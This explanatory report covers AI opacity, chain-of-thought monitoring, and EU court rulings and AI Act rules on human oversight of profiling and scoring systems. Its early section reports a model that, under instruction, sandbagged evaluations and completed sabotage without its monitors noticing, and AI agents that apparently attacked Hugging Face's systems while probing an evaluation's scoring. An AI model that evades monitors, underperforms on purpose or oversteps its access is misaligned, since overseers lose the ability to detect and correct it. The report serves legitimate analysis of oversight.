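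An experiment with Sonnet 4.5 shows even more clearly that the reasons a model writes can differ from the cause of its answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of options with no agreed answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then asked again, but began the answer themselves by choosing the option the model had rejected. In 88 per cent of cases, the model went on to argue for that option. The researchers had made the choice, so the arguments could not have been the reason for it. When they began the answer with a factual error, or with an obviously wrong account of someone else's preferences, the model argued for what they had written only 3 per cent of the time.

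Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more likely to be part of the cause than an explanation it writes afterwards. A standard model can do only a fixed number of steps between one word and the next, so for a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Someone who reads that text sees some of the actual working. But the text can still mislead. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which a model worked backwards from the answer it was meant to reach and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it.

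Developers use written reasoning mainly to catch misbehaviour, which requires less than a full explanation. A monitor, usually another model, only has to flag suspicious text. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has said that this monitoring helped its researchers reduce bad behaviour in its models. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' behaviour, messages and reasoning, and concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how a cybersecurity evaluation was scored.

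### GPT-6 Astra and harder monitoring

According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-signed a paper in mid-2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical document published with the model, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths.

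OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed. The testers found no sign that it hides messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI takes this to mean that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This would make sense if longer tasks still force the model to write out its reasoning.

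Most of these results come from tests in which people told the model to hide what it was doing, so they show what it can do, not what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is less reassuring if the flags depend heavily on the written reasoning, because some of the drop could then come from misbehaviour being harder to see.

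OpenAI's published explanation of the decline is incomplete, and the model's design is one possible cause. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their internal activity through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation before writing anything. The safety experts who talked to Fortune (2026) mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They were less concerned that it had already made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

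Their concern bears on how far opacity excuses a developer. Burrell's third form of opacity, which comes from scale, is hard to avoid in a large model. But a company that picks an architecture knowing it will leave less of the reasoning in writing has chosen to make the model more opaque, even if its only aim was efficiency. OpenAI says that keeping the reasoning readable is a core goal of its research. It also concludes from the Astra results that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its written reasoning. The Jacobian lens is meant to provide one.

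### Code that models write

Developers may also be losing their understanding of ordinary software, because models now write much of it. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the company sells Claude as a programming tool. It also doesn't show whether engineers studied every line or approved each change because the tests passed. Code is far easier to understand than weights, since engineers can read it, run it one line at a time, and change a line to see what breaks. If they no longer understand it, that is probably because there is too much of it to study in the time they have. They also can't ask a colleague why he chose a particular limit, and if they ask the model, it may give a plausible reason that had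 nothing to do with the choice, as when a model says it carried the 1 in a sum it worked out another way. A company could test how much its engineers still understand by picking merged changes at random and asking whoever approved each one to predict what the code will do with an unusual input.

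## European court rulings on passenger screening and credit scoring

In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that police may not screen air passengers with self-learning systems that can change their own criteria. One of its reasons was that nobody might be able to tell a passenger why such a system had picked him out. In two later rulings on credit scoring, the court required companies to explain their results to customers, however complicated their models are.

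### How police screen air passengers

The EU's 2016 Passenger Name Record Directive requires airlines to hand over booking data on everyone who flies into or out of the EU. A police unit in each member state searches the data for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian civil rights group, asked Belgium's constitutional court to annul the national law implementing the directive, and that court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

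Under the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* ruling (2022), software first compares each passenger's data with databases of wanted people and objects, or with "pre-determined criteria". An officer must then review every match individually before the passenger information unit may pass it to the authorities that can act. Those authorities may not base a decision that seriously affects the passenger on the automated match alone.

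The databases find people the police are already looking for, while the criteria are meant to find people unknown to them. The legal scholar Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), quotes the European Commission's example of a passenger who flies a route that drug smugglers often use, bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. An experienced officer could write that rule, but a computer could also derive rules from records of past offenders. According to Thönnes (2021), policy papers from before the ruling generally treated the second method as the likely source of the criteria.

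François Biltgen, one of the judges in the case, reports that five out of six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches (Biltgen (2024), in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*). Even good software can produce such a figure, because the people it looks for are so rare. Suppose that 100 of a million passengers deserve a closer look, and that the software finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 450 others. It has then flagged fewer than one in 2,000 innocent passengers, yet 450 of its 540 matches, or five in six, are wrong. Because so many matches are false, the Court held that the scheme's suitability essentially depends on the officers' review.

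### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

In paragraph 194, the Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out artificial intelligence in "self-learning systems ('machine learning')" that can change how they assess people, including the criteria and the weight of each, "without human intervention or review". If a system adjusts its weights overnight, it will assess the next day's passengers by criteria that nobody determined in advance.

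In the next paragraph, the Court wrote that, given how artificial intelligence works, it might be impossible to understand why a program had matched a particular passenger. The officer who reviews the match would then have nothing to check it against, so the review could become pointless, and so could monitoring by regulators. The passenger might also lose the effective legal remedy guaranteed by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If police stop him because of the cash rule, he can show that he paid by card or argue that the rule is unfair to people without bank accounts. If they stop him because of a learned score that nobody can explain, he may suspect that his origin counted against him but has no way to prove it.

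The argument is sound for a large model, but it doesn't apply to all machine learning. Training also produced the Dutch childcare scorecards, which were only a page or two long.

A simple list can also be opaque to the official who relies on it. In a 2006 case that Biltgen describes, Spain had turned away two Algerians married to Spanish citizens solely because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared border database. The alerts gave no reasons. The Court ruled that Spain should have checked whether either person posed a genuine and serious threat, and that Germany should have supplied further information so that it could. Somebody in Germany presumably knew the reasons for the alerts, but there may be nobody who knows why a self-learning system flagged a person.

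### How much machine learning the ruling forbids

Readers of the judgment disagreed about its scope from the start. A news report, EU Reporter's *Use of airline passenger data must be limited, top EU court says*, described a ban on machine learning. A press release, Patrick Breyer's *Court ruling on passenger data*, described a narrower ban on "black box" machine learning for assigning risk values to passengers. Verfassungsblog (2022), published two days after the judgment, read it as a limit on using self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria, which would also cover systems that stop learning before release. Gerards calls paragraph 194 ambiguous and thinks it allows machine learning to set the criteria, but only under very strict conditions. Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the exact scope debatable and says it is clear only that the Court insists on meaningful human involvement.

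The ruling is hard to interpret largely because the Court put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if the two were the same. If the words about changing "without human intervention or review" describe machine learning in general, the Court barred all of it. If they describe only one kind of system, the Court barred only systems that change after release without anyone checking.

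The opacity argument favours the broad reading, because it applies equally to a model that never changes. Rotterdam's 500 decision trees stayed the same between annual retrainings, but that would not have made them any easier for a passenger to dispute. The Advocate General, the court's legal adviser, had also cited a lack of transparency, but *A cautious green light for technology-driven mass surveillance* interprets him as excluding only "at least some" machine-learning systems.

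The wording of paragraph 194 favours the narrow reading, because the phrase about human intervention or review would be unnecessary if the Court had meant to exclude every learned model. The Court also requires police to review and update their criteria regularly, so it can't have objected merely to the criteria changing. Biltgen could have settled the question in his 2024 talk, but he repeated the Court's wording almost exactly.

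Taken alone, paragraph 194 seems to support the narrow reading better. But the Court also listed safeguards that apply to any screening method, and these would be hard to meet with a model nobody can explain, even if the model never changed. The choice between the two readings therefore matters most for learned models that people can understand, which only the broad reading excludes.

### A model retrained every month

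Suppose a police unit retrains a large neural network each month and doesn't change it in between. An official signs a form approving each new version, though she can't interpret its weights. On the broad reading, this is illegal with or without her signature. On the narrow reading, the unit could argue that it is legal, because the system doesn't change itself and a person intervenes before each version is used. Whether her signature counts as "review" depends on what she checked before signing.

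She could check a good deal. She could compare the old and new versions on last month's passengers and count how many of each one's matches turned out to be right. She could also see whether the new version picks out more people of a particular origin. These tests would cover much of what the Court requires on false matches and discrimination. The other safeguards are harder to satisfy:

| What the Court requires | With the unreadable monthly model |
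|---|---|
| Police update a criterion when the circumstances that justified it change | Nobody ever gave a justification for any of the weights |
| The criteria cover facts in a passenger's favour as well as against | Tests on altered records can show some of this |
| Officers have clear, objective standards for reviewing a match | They can check the passenger's circumstances, but not the model's reason |
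| The unit keeps documentation of all processing | Possible, if it saves every version and the data it used |
| Passengers can understand how the criteria and programs work | Possible only in very general terms |
| A judge can examine the criteria and how the programs apply them | The judge receives weights that even the official could not read |

The Court allows police to withhold the criteria from the passenger at first, but he must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If he goes to court, he can examine the criteria themselves, unless state security is at risk.

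The model would therefore probably fail on the narrow reading too, and retraining would be the smaller part of the problem. If the unit instead used its monthly training to produce a thirty-row scorecard, the official could read it and remove any row without a sensible reason. This scorecard would probably satisfy the narrow reading, but the broad one would still forbid it.

Retraining does add one practical difficulty. A passenger whom police stop in May may not get a hearing until autumn, and the judge will need the May version. (The EU's AI Act has separate rules on changes after release, which the next section covers.)

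### Amnesty's proposed ban

The Court was interpreting a single directive. Amnesty International's proposal after the Dutch childcare scandal is much wider, since it would ban self-learning algorithms from all government decisions that seriously affect people. The ban would apply at the point of use, so an agency could not avoid it by showing that it had built or supervised its system carefully. The advantages are that nobody would have to sue first, and people's protection would not depend on whether an overworked case worker looked properly at a file.

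What a ban on self-learning systems covers depends on how it defines them. A ban on systems that change by themselves would probably not have covered the models used by the Dutch tax office and Rotterdam, since staff seem to have retrained them each time. A ban on every model that learns from data would have covered both, but also Amsterdam's readable Smart Check.

A ban would also not stop some of the worst practices. An official could have written the nationality indicator into an ordinary checklist, and the rules that made families repay everything because of a missing signature involved no algorithm.

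Gerards criticises the Court for preferring human judgement, and her criticism applies equally to Amnesty. Officers who draw up profiles from experience also think in stereotypes, and she sees no clear reason to expect fewer false matches or more transparency from them. Amsterdam's tests support her, since the city found bias in its own case workers. She also points out that an algorithm that can't adapt to new data soon loses its relevance. She prefers procedural protection through good records, precise standards for reviewers, and full access for courts and regulators. She also wishes the Court had demanded safeguards against discrimination in the training itself.

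Outdated models are a weak objection to a narrow ban, because an agency can retrain a model and test it before using it again. Such a ban would burden governments little, but the Dutch cases suggest it would prevent little harm. A ban on models that nobody can read would have stopped Rotterdam's model and is closer to the Court's argument about remedies. It would not have stopped the tax office's model, which was readable but still discriminated.

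### When a credit score is itself a decision

Outside policing, the main protection comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court treats this as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

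The first of the two credit cases concerned SCHUFA, a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay loans. A bank refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. She asked the company what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but refused to say which data it had used or how much each item counted, because it considered this a trade secret. It also argued that the banks, rather than SCHUFA, made the decisions.

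If SCHUFA had been right, it would have had no duty to tell her how it had calculated the score. The bank would have had that duty but generally didn't know how the score was calculated. The CJEU (2023) closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone.

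The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, this finding made the score a decision. The agency's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use the score. If one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another studies each file and lends to 40 of every 100, the same score is probably a decision at the first bank but probably not at the second. The Court did not specify the refusal rate at which a score becomes a decision.

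Lenders therefore have a reason to have a person review the score before they refuse credit, but whether this helps applicants depends on what the reviewer can do. The legal scholar Nimród Mike (2026) considers the review rubber-stamping when reviewers have no criteria for interpreting an output or no authority to depart from it. Automation bias has the same effect, because the more readily a bank's staff accept a score, the stronger the case that the score was the decision.

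Mike would also consider how several automated steps together affect someone's credit or public benefits, and he counts a flag as significant if it changes a person's standing within a system. The Dutch childcare model is a good test of this approach. A high score could lead the tax office to withhold a family's payment before a case worker had finished. The office could have argued that Article 22 did not apply because a case worker decided every application, but on the SCHUFA reasoning, a court might well have treated the selection itself as a decision.

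The Court left it to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German statute on scoring counts as a law that authorises such decisions. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts. Without a valid authorisation or another exception, SCHUFA's scoring would breach the prohibition.

### What a refused customer can demand

The second credit case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract. An automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit, which could hardly explain the refusal.

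An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not told her enough. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had now told her enough, although it had provided nothing new. She went to court again, and the Viennese judges appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. His list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data are given the same value. He also wanted her to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's answer.

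In February 2025 the CJEU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people in her position have a right to an explanation of both how the automated process works and the result it produced. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this duty, because she could not follow either. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the one the company sent her, the company must explain how it reached the profile it actually used.

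The Court also suggested that the judges in Vienna could accept a simpler explanation, one that tells the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Lighthouse Reports produced this kind of case explanation for Rotterdam, and most people would find it more useful than a formula.

An explanation of what would have changed the result also lets the company choose which changes to mention. Suppose the operator accepts scores of 50 or more and the customer has 44. She would have scored 52 if she had lived longer at her address, and 51 if she had been ten years older. If the company mentions only the address, its explanation is true, but she won't learn that being older would also have got her the contract. A judge who accepts this kind of explanation should therefore ask for every change that would have reversed the result, especially those involving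 age, sex or origin.

AlgoSoc (2024) had noted a related tension in the Advocate General's opinion in this case. He wanted explanations to be short and easy to understand, but also to contain an objectively verifiable link between method and result. A short text usually leaves out the details needed to verify that link. The judgment eases the tension a little, because a court or regulator can do the checking.

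### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to disclose more, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that a country can't decide this in advance for all cases. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's data, as the expert's list of scores presumably would.

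A customer may therefore still not be told the full method, but secrecy no longer prevents a judge from checking whether the company's account is true. That matters in this case because the account contradicted the refusal. According to Biltgen's summary, the Advocate General thought that companies would not normally have to reveal the algorithm itself but should disclose the criteria and their weighting.

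This procedure mainly addresses secrecy, one of Jenna Burrell's three forms of opacity. Another, lack of skill, remains a problem because a judge who receives a scoring model needs someone who can test it. The Viennese court hired an expert for this reason.

### Companies that cannot explain their own models

Dun & Bradstreet never claimed that it did not understand its own model, so the Court did not rule on that situation. The Court came closest when it wrote that the complexity of the operations does not relieve a company of its duty to explain. The Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that the company should have provided the information or at least given adequate reasons why it could not. But the Austrian court was dealing with a claim of secrecy, and the Court of Justice did not adopt its statement as a rule, so the statement is weak support for a company that wants to plead ignorance,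 even with detailed reasons.

*Legal and technical feasibility of the GDPR's quest for explanation* points out that a duty to explain makes sense only if explanations are technically possible. They usually are for credit scores. The company can change one item at a time in the customer's record and rerun the model to see how the score changes, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model. A lender that says it does not know why its model rejected someone has therefore probably not tried to find out.

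However, the method shows which changes would have reversed a refusal, but not why the model uses those data. For example, it would not show why the lender's model in the first section used jobs instead of salaries. A strict judge might say that this does not explain the "principles" the company applied, although the Court's own suggestion implies that it can be enough.

The company also needs the version of the model that produced the score. If it retrains every month, a customer who was turned down in May and asks for an explanation in August needs a test of the May model on her May data. The company could not compile the Viennese expert's list from its ordinary records, because scores from the six months before and after hers would come from about a dozen versions of the model. It would have to rescore the other customers with the May version, which it can do only if it kept both that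 version and their data. A company that uses online learning would need to save a copy of the model each time it scored someone.

A company with an unexplainable model could also try to avoid the duty to explain by having an employee make the final decision. The GDPR guarantees such an explanation only for automated decisions, so a customer may lose it once a person with real authority decides. Human review, which the Court required as an extra protection for air passengers, could then leave a credit customer with less information. After SCHUFA, though, this works only if the employee doesn't simply follow the score, and an employee who doesn't know what a score means will struggle to find reasons to overrule it.

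## Human oversight and continued learning under the EU AI Act

In the passenger data case, the EU's highest court doubted that an officer could usefully review a match nobody can explain. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, still relies heavily on human review. Its strictest duties, including a requirement that people be able to oversee the system, apply to systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk uses include welfare benefit assessments, credit scoring, and much police and border work, so most of the profiling systems described above would probably count. Social media feeds and general chatbots mostly fall outside this class.

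The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into use, and the deployer, who uses it. A city that builds and uses its own welfare model is both provider and deployer.

### What the overseer must be able to do

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It lists what the overseer must be able to do, and each ability depends on someone's prior knowledge.

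| The overseer must be able to | What somebody has to know first | Could the developer lack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | How often it errs, and for whom | Yes, without tests on the people it will score |
| Stay aware of automation bias | How reviewers behave | Hardly, since the research is public |
| Interpret the output correctly | What a score stands for and, on a strict reading, why this person got it | Often, in a large model |
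| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Facts about the case from outside the system | The reviewer is more likely to lack them |
| Stop the system safely | How to halt it, and what will replace it | Rarely |

Only the duty to interpret the output might require an explanation of individual cases. The article qualifies this duty by referring to the interpretation tools and methods "available", and all five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could therefore argue that the overseer only needs to know what a score means, and that no available tool can show why a particular person received it. That argument is probably fair for a large neural network, but it would be unconvincing for a welfare model, since Lighthouse Reports explained scores from Rotterdam's 500 decision trees by changing one characteristic at a time.

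People can misread a model's score even if they can follow every step of the calculation. A caseworker using Amsterdam's readable Smart Check model might assume that 57 of every 100 people who score 0.57 deserve an investigation, but the model overestimated that share because of the cases it was trained on.

The power to override an output helps reviewers only if they have some reason to use it. The Dutch benefits officials received a risk score without an explanation, which gave them no reason to override it.

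The Act also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, criticises how unevenly the law divides responsibility for automation bias. The provider must make overseers aware of the bias, but much of it comes from how the deployer organises the work, such as by setting daily quotas for reviewers, and an on-screen warning does little to counter that.

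### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as welfare and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

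If a provider releases a system before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment does not specify whether retraining changes a system's design. A lender that launches a scoring model in November 2027 and retrains it every month with the same code and inputs could argue that retraining never changes the design, and so put off compliance indefinitely. A city that launched the same model then would have less than three years to comply. The lender would still have to comply with data protection law, including the rulings on credit scores.

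The amendment also weakened the general duty to train staff. Companies must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A separate requirement still says that overseers must be competent, so a deployer whose reviewers don't understand the system can't rely on the weaker duty.

### Feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the data the systems later learn from. A welfare model that learns from the investigations it triggered poses this risk. A provider can do much to reduce it without understanding the model's mechanism. As the example of groups A and B showed, the provider can label cases by how officials selected them and keep checking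 a random sample.

Article 15 may not cover every system that needs such measures. *Recital 128*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". On this wording, a model that staff retrain once a year, as Rotterdam's did, might not count, even though a yearly feedback loop can do as much damage as a daily one. Article 10 narrows this gap by requiring providers of such models to examine their training data for bias, and it specifically mentions outputs that influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15.

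To check whether its model keeps sending investigators to the same ethnic group, a deployer needs data on ethnic origin, which EU law normally restricts. The 2026 amendment lets deployers use such data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, and again specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs. But it does not require deployers to check for bias, so a deployer that prefers not to know about a feedback loop can choose not to use the data.

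### Planned and unplanned changes

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or one that alters the system's purpose. Changes that a system makes as it learns don't count if the provider determined them in advance, included them in the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

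A sensible reading of "pre-determined" in this exception would require the provider to specify at least the system's inputs, the retraining schedule and the tests that each new version must pass. The provider can specify these in advance even though it can't list the system's future weights, since people use learning systems to find rules that nobody could write down beforehand.

The exception then protects people only as well as the tests do. The lender's model from the first section refused a temporary worker in May and accepted her in June. Suppose the lender's plan allows monthly retraining as long as accuracy stays above 99.9 per cent. Both versions reach 99.95 per cent, so the switch from jobs to salaries counts as a planned change, although nobody intended it. A rule that no more than 1 per cent of decisions may change wouldn't help either, because only ten customers in 10,000 get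 a different result. Somebody would have to look at those ten cases and notice that the customers with a salary but no permanent job had all moved from refusal to acceptance.

For most of the listed uses, including welfare and credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The same company therefore writes the plan and decides whether it is good enough, and a regulator may not see the plan until something goes wrong. Companies that update their software constantly have a strong interest in which updates regulators count as substantial modifications. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper on this question, is part of a series whose supporters included Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

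After release, providers must also monitor how their systems perform. The European Commission was going to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan, but the 2026 amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, allows a similar exception but controls it more strictly. In December 2022, Congress gave it the power to approve "predetermined change control plans", and the agency published its final guidance on plans for AI software two years later.

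A plan has three parts. Suppose a company sells a program that looks for broken wrists in X-rays. The company first describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the program on images from new scanners. It then sets out a protocol covering where the images will come from, how it will retrain the program, which tests a new version must pass and how it will tell hospitals about the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can release each version that follows the plan without a new application. Extending the program to broken ankles would fall outside this plan and would generally need a new application.

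The main difference from the EU's rules for welfare and credit is that an outside body reads the plan before anyone relies on it. Medical devices sold in Europe often need an outside assessment too. An FDA reviewer could notice that a plan sets a pass mark for patients overall but none for elderly patients, or that it compares each version only with the previous one. If the first version finds 95 per cent of fractures and each update may lose one percentage point, ten updates could lower the figure to 85 per cent while following the plan. Comparing every version with the first prevents this.

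Both systems depend on testing, so neither requires anyone to know what the model computes. Testing suits medical devices, because later scans usually show whether a wrist was broken. It suits welfare models less well, because a plan can't make up for a test whose right answers depend on who judges the case. Amsterdam admitted that its category "worth investigating" was subjective.

### A reviewer who adds errors

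Human reviewers are supposed to catch errors in individual outputs that the tests missed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that provide for human oversight and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do this. The research he reviewed suggests that they mostly can't. People override algorithms often enough, but in the wrong cases, and neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this. Green argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems.

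A reviewer whose judgement is better than random can still do harm. Suppose a model rightly flags 700 people for investigation and wrongly flags 300. A reviewer who overrides 20 per cent of the wrong flags and 10 per cent of the right ones corrects 60 errors but introduces 70.

| | Right flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 700 | 300 |
| Overridden by the reviewer | 70 | 60 |
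| Still standing | 630 | 240 |

The reviewer corrects 60 mistakes by overriding wrong flags but makes 70 new ones by overriding right flags, so the total number of mistakes rises from 300 to 310. This happens even though she is twice as likely to override any given wrong flag as any given right one. Overriding the same number of flags at random would have corrected only 39 mistakes. The agency's figures would even seem to improve, because 72 per cent of the remaining flags are right, compared with 70 per cent before.

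Whether a reviewer reduces the number of errors depends on her and on the model:

c ÷ s > p ÷ (1 − p)

Here c is the share of wrong flags she overrides, s is the share of right flags she overrides, and p is the share of the model's flags that are right. In the example, c ÷ s is 2 and p ÷ (1 − p) is 2.33, so she spoils slightly more flags than she corrects. If 90 per cent of the flags were right, she would have to be nine times as likely to override a wrong flag as a right one to break even. Reviewers are therefore most useful when the model's flags are often wrong. In the invented passenger example from the previous section, the software produced 450 wrong matches and 90 right ones. The same reviewer would correct 90 of the wrong matches and overturn 9 of the right ones.

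Counting errors equally may also be a mistake. If a needless fraud investigation does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a missed overpayment, correcting 60 needless investigations is worth missing 70 overpayments. An agency should decide beforehand how to weigh the two errors, because otherwise it can call almost any pattern of overrides a success.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can lift this requirement for police and border work. If two reviewers as good as the one above work independently, and either can reject a match, together they reject 36 per cent of the wrong matches and 19 per cent of the right ones. Of 1,000 matches, they reject 108 wrong ones and 133 right ones. This may be worthwhile if a wrong match can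 lead to an arrest. But if both reviewers trust the software for the same reasons, the second will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

### What experiments have found

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in a 2025 study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between candidates for jobs or loans with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, others from one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system's advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still influenced their decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

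This result is less surprising given that a reviewer judges one pair of candidates at a time. A recommendation to hire Marco instead of Giulia can be reasonable on its own. Discrimination shows up only as a pattern over many decisions, which is hard to notice when judging each pair separately.

Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington reached a similar conclusion in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

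Doctors whom Qazi and colleagues studied in Pakistan in 2025 followed a chatbot's bad advice despite their expertise and training. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from the chatbot. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their average score was 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small and, because it had no group without training, it can't show whether the training helped.

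The design of the review task also affects how often people accept an AI system's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check data that an AI system had extracted from documents. Some only had to mark errors, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was less work. An agency that requires a written justification for every override, but none for agreement, gives its reviewers the same incentive to agree.

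Most of these people worked briefly on artificial cases with little at stake. Real reviewers may take more care but may also have less time. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave staff wrong risk scores for a time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. They did not know about the fault, but they had heard the calls and could look up the families' records, so they had other information to check the score against.

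*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader review of 106 experiments, is consistent with both this case and the arithmetic. It found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to fall short when they were worse. Putting a hurried official in charge of a model that outperforms her, without giving her any information the model lacks, is therefore close to the worst arrangement.

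### The moral crumple zone

Even if human reviewers catch few errors, agencies and companies may still want them, because a reviewer can take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and its owners, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

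One of her examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on those mistakes. But because the pilots had relied on automation for years, they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over just when the speed sensors had failed.

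Green applies Elish's argument to government. Suppose one official has to review the 1,000 flags from the earlier example every month. With 160 working hours, she has less than ten minutes for each person, and she can't see why the model flagged them. When a wrong flag ruins a family, her managers can truthfully say that a human made the decision. But the people who set her workload, chose the model and decided not to test it had far more control over the outcome.

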